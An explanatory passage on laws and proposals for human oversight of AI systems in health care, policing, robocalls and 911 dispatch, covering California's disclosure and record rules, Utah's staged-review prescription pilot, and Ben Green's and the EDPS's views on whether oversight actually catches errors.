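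California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, lets health providers omit the disclaimer that a message was generated by AI if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. This is practical for letters, but a phone agent composes its replies during the call, so the clinic using it will normally have to include the disclaimer. In audio interactions, the disclaimer must be given at both the start and the end.

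The record-keeping rule for California police may be the most useful for measuring oversight. Since January 2026, departments have had to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the tool and the footage it used. An auditor could use these records to check what officers missed, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

The main federal rule for outgoing calls is that a company generally needs the recipient's consent before its voice agent phones. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that this rule applies to AI-generated voices, because they count as "artificial" under the 1991 law on robocalls. The rule does not require a person to supervise the call.

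None of these rules was written for 911 centres. The centres themselves seem to have set most of the limits that protect callers. New Orleans, for example, returns callers to the human queue unless they answer "yes".

### Utah loosens review in stages

A regulator can also require close review at first and relax it as a system builds a record. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the schedule for relaxing review. The pilot began on 5 October 2026, and the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

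| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The schedule shows how a regulator can design such a rule, but not how well this system or voice agents in general perform.

The early stages can detect only fairly common errors. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, the first 100 would have a 61% chance of including none. Even if physicians found no errors in all 500, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and reversible. For an agent that adjusts insulin, a regulator would want many more cases before relaxing the checks.

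Any such schedule also needs a way to return to stricter oversight. An update to the model could make the first 500 results a poor guide to the next 500, so a cautious regulator would require full approval again after a major change. The regulator might also base each step on the error rate, including how many planted errors the physician caught, as well as the number of patients.

### Do oversight rules protect people or excuse bad systems?

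Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that staff could depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

Green argues that these policies offer little protection, citing evidence that people struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is and often defer to it when it is wrong or override it when it is right. The policies still make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that person, who may have had no realistic chance of preventing it.

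The clinic's misheard dose shows how this could happen. If a nurse approved the entry "painkiller, fifteen milligrams, as prescribed", the clinic could say that a professional had checked it. The nurse would be the obvious person to blame, although the error began in speech recognition and the approval screen showed no sign of it. California's police law carries a similar risk, because the officer must sign that the facts are correct. But the law requires the draft to be kept, which could show that the software introduced an error.

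Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit that justification to public review before adopting the algorithm. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it and to describe how they will carry out human oversight, but it doesn't require them to show that the oversight catches errors.

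Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the AI Act doesn't rely on the overseer alone, because it has separate requirements for accuracy and risk management. Article 14 aims particularly at risks that remain despite the other requirements. The EDPS also rejects using people to make up for a bad system. Its checklist advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

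The rules also give overseers legal grounds to make demands of their employers. Without them, a dispatcher may have no way to insist on training or a working override button. A patient or debtor can also appeal to an overseer who has the power to change the outcome, which matters even if that overseer misses many errors on first reading.

Evidence since 2022 mostly supports Green's doubts about how well people can catch errors. The radiologists in the 2023 study followed wrong suggestions, and the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. One of Ufonia's own checkers cleared a patient whom Dora had correctly flagged. But oversight sometimes works: human review removed most of the significant errors from notes made by speech recognition. There is much less evidence on Green's other claim, that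 oversight rules lead organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Testing it would require comparing similar agencies with and without such rules.

Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both EU laws neglect the quality of oversight. A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that an organisation could measure it by recording every override, tracking the share of errors that overseers detect, testing how overseers decide without the system's help, and planting errors to see whether they respond. It also recommends that overseers be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for the EU's own institutions, so a dispatch centre or a debt collector has no duty to use it.
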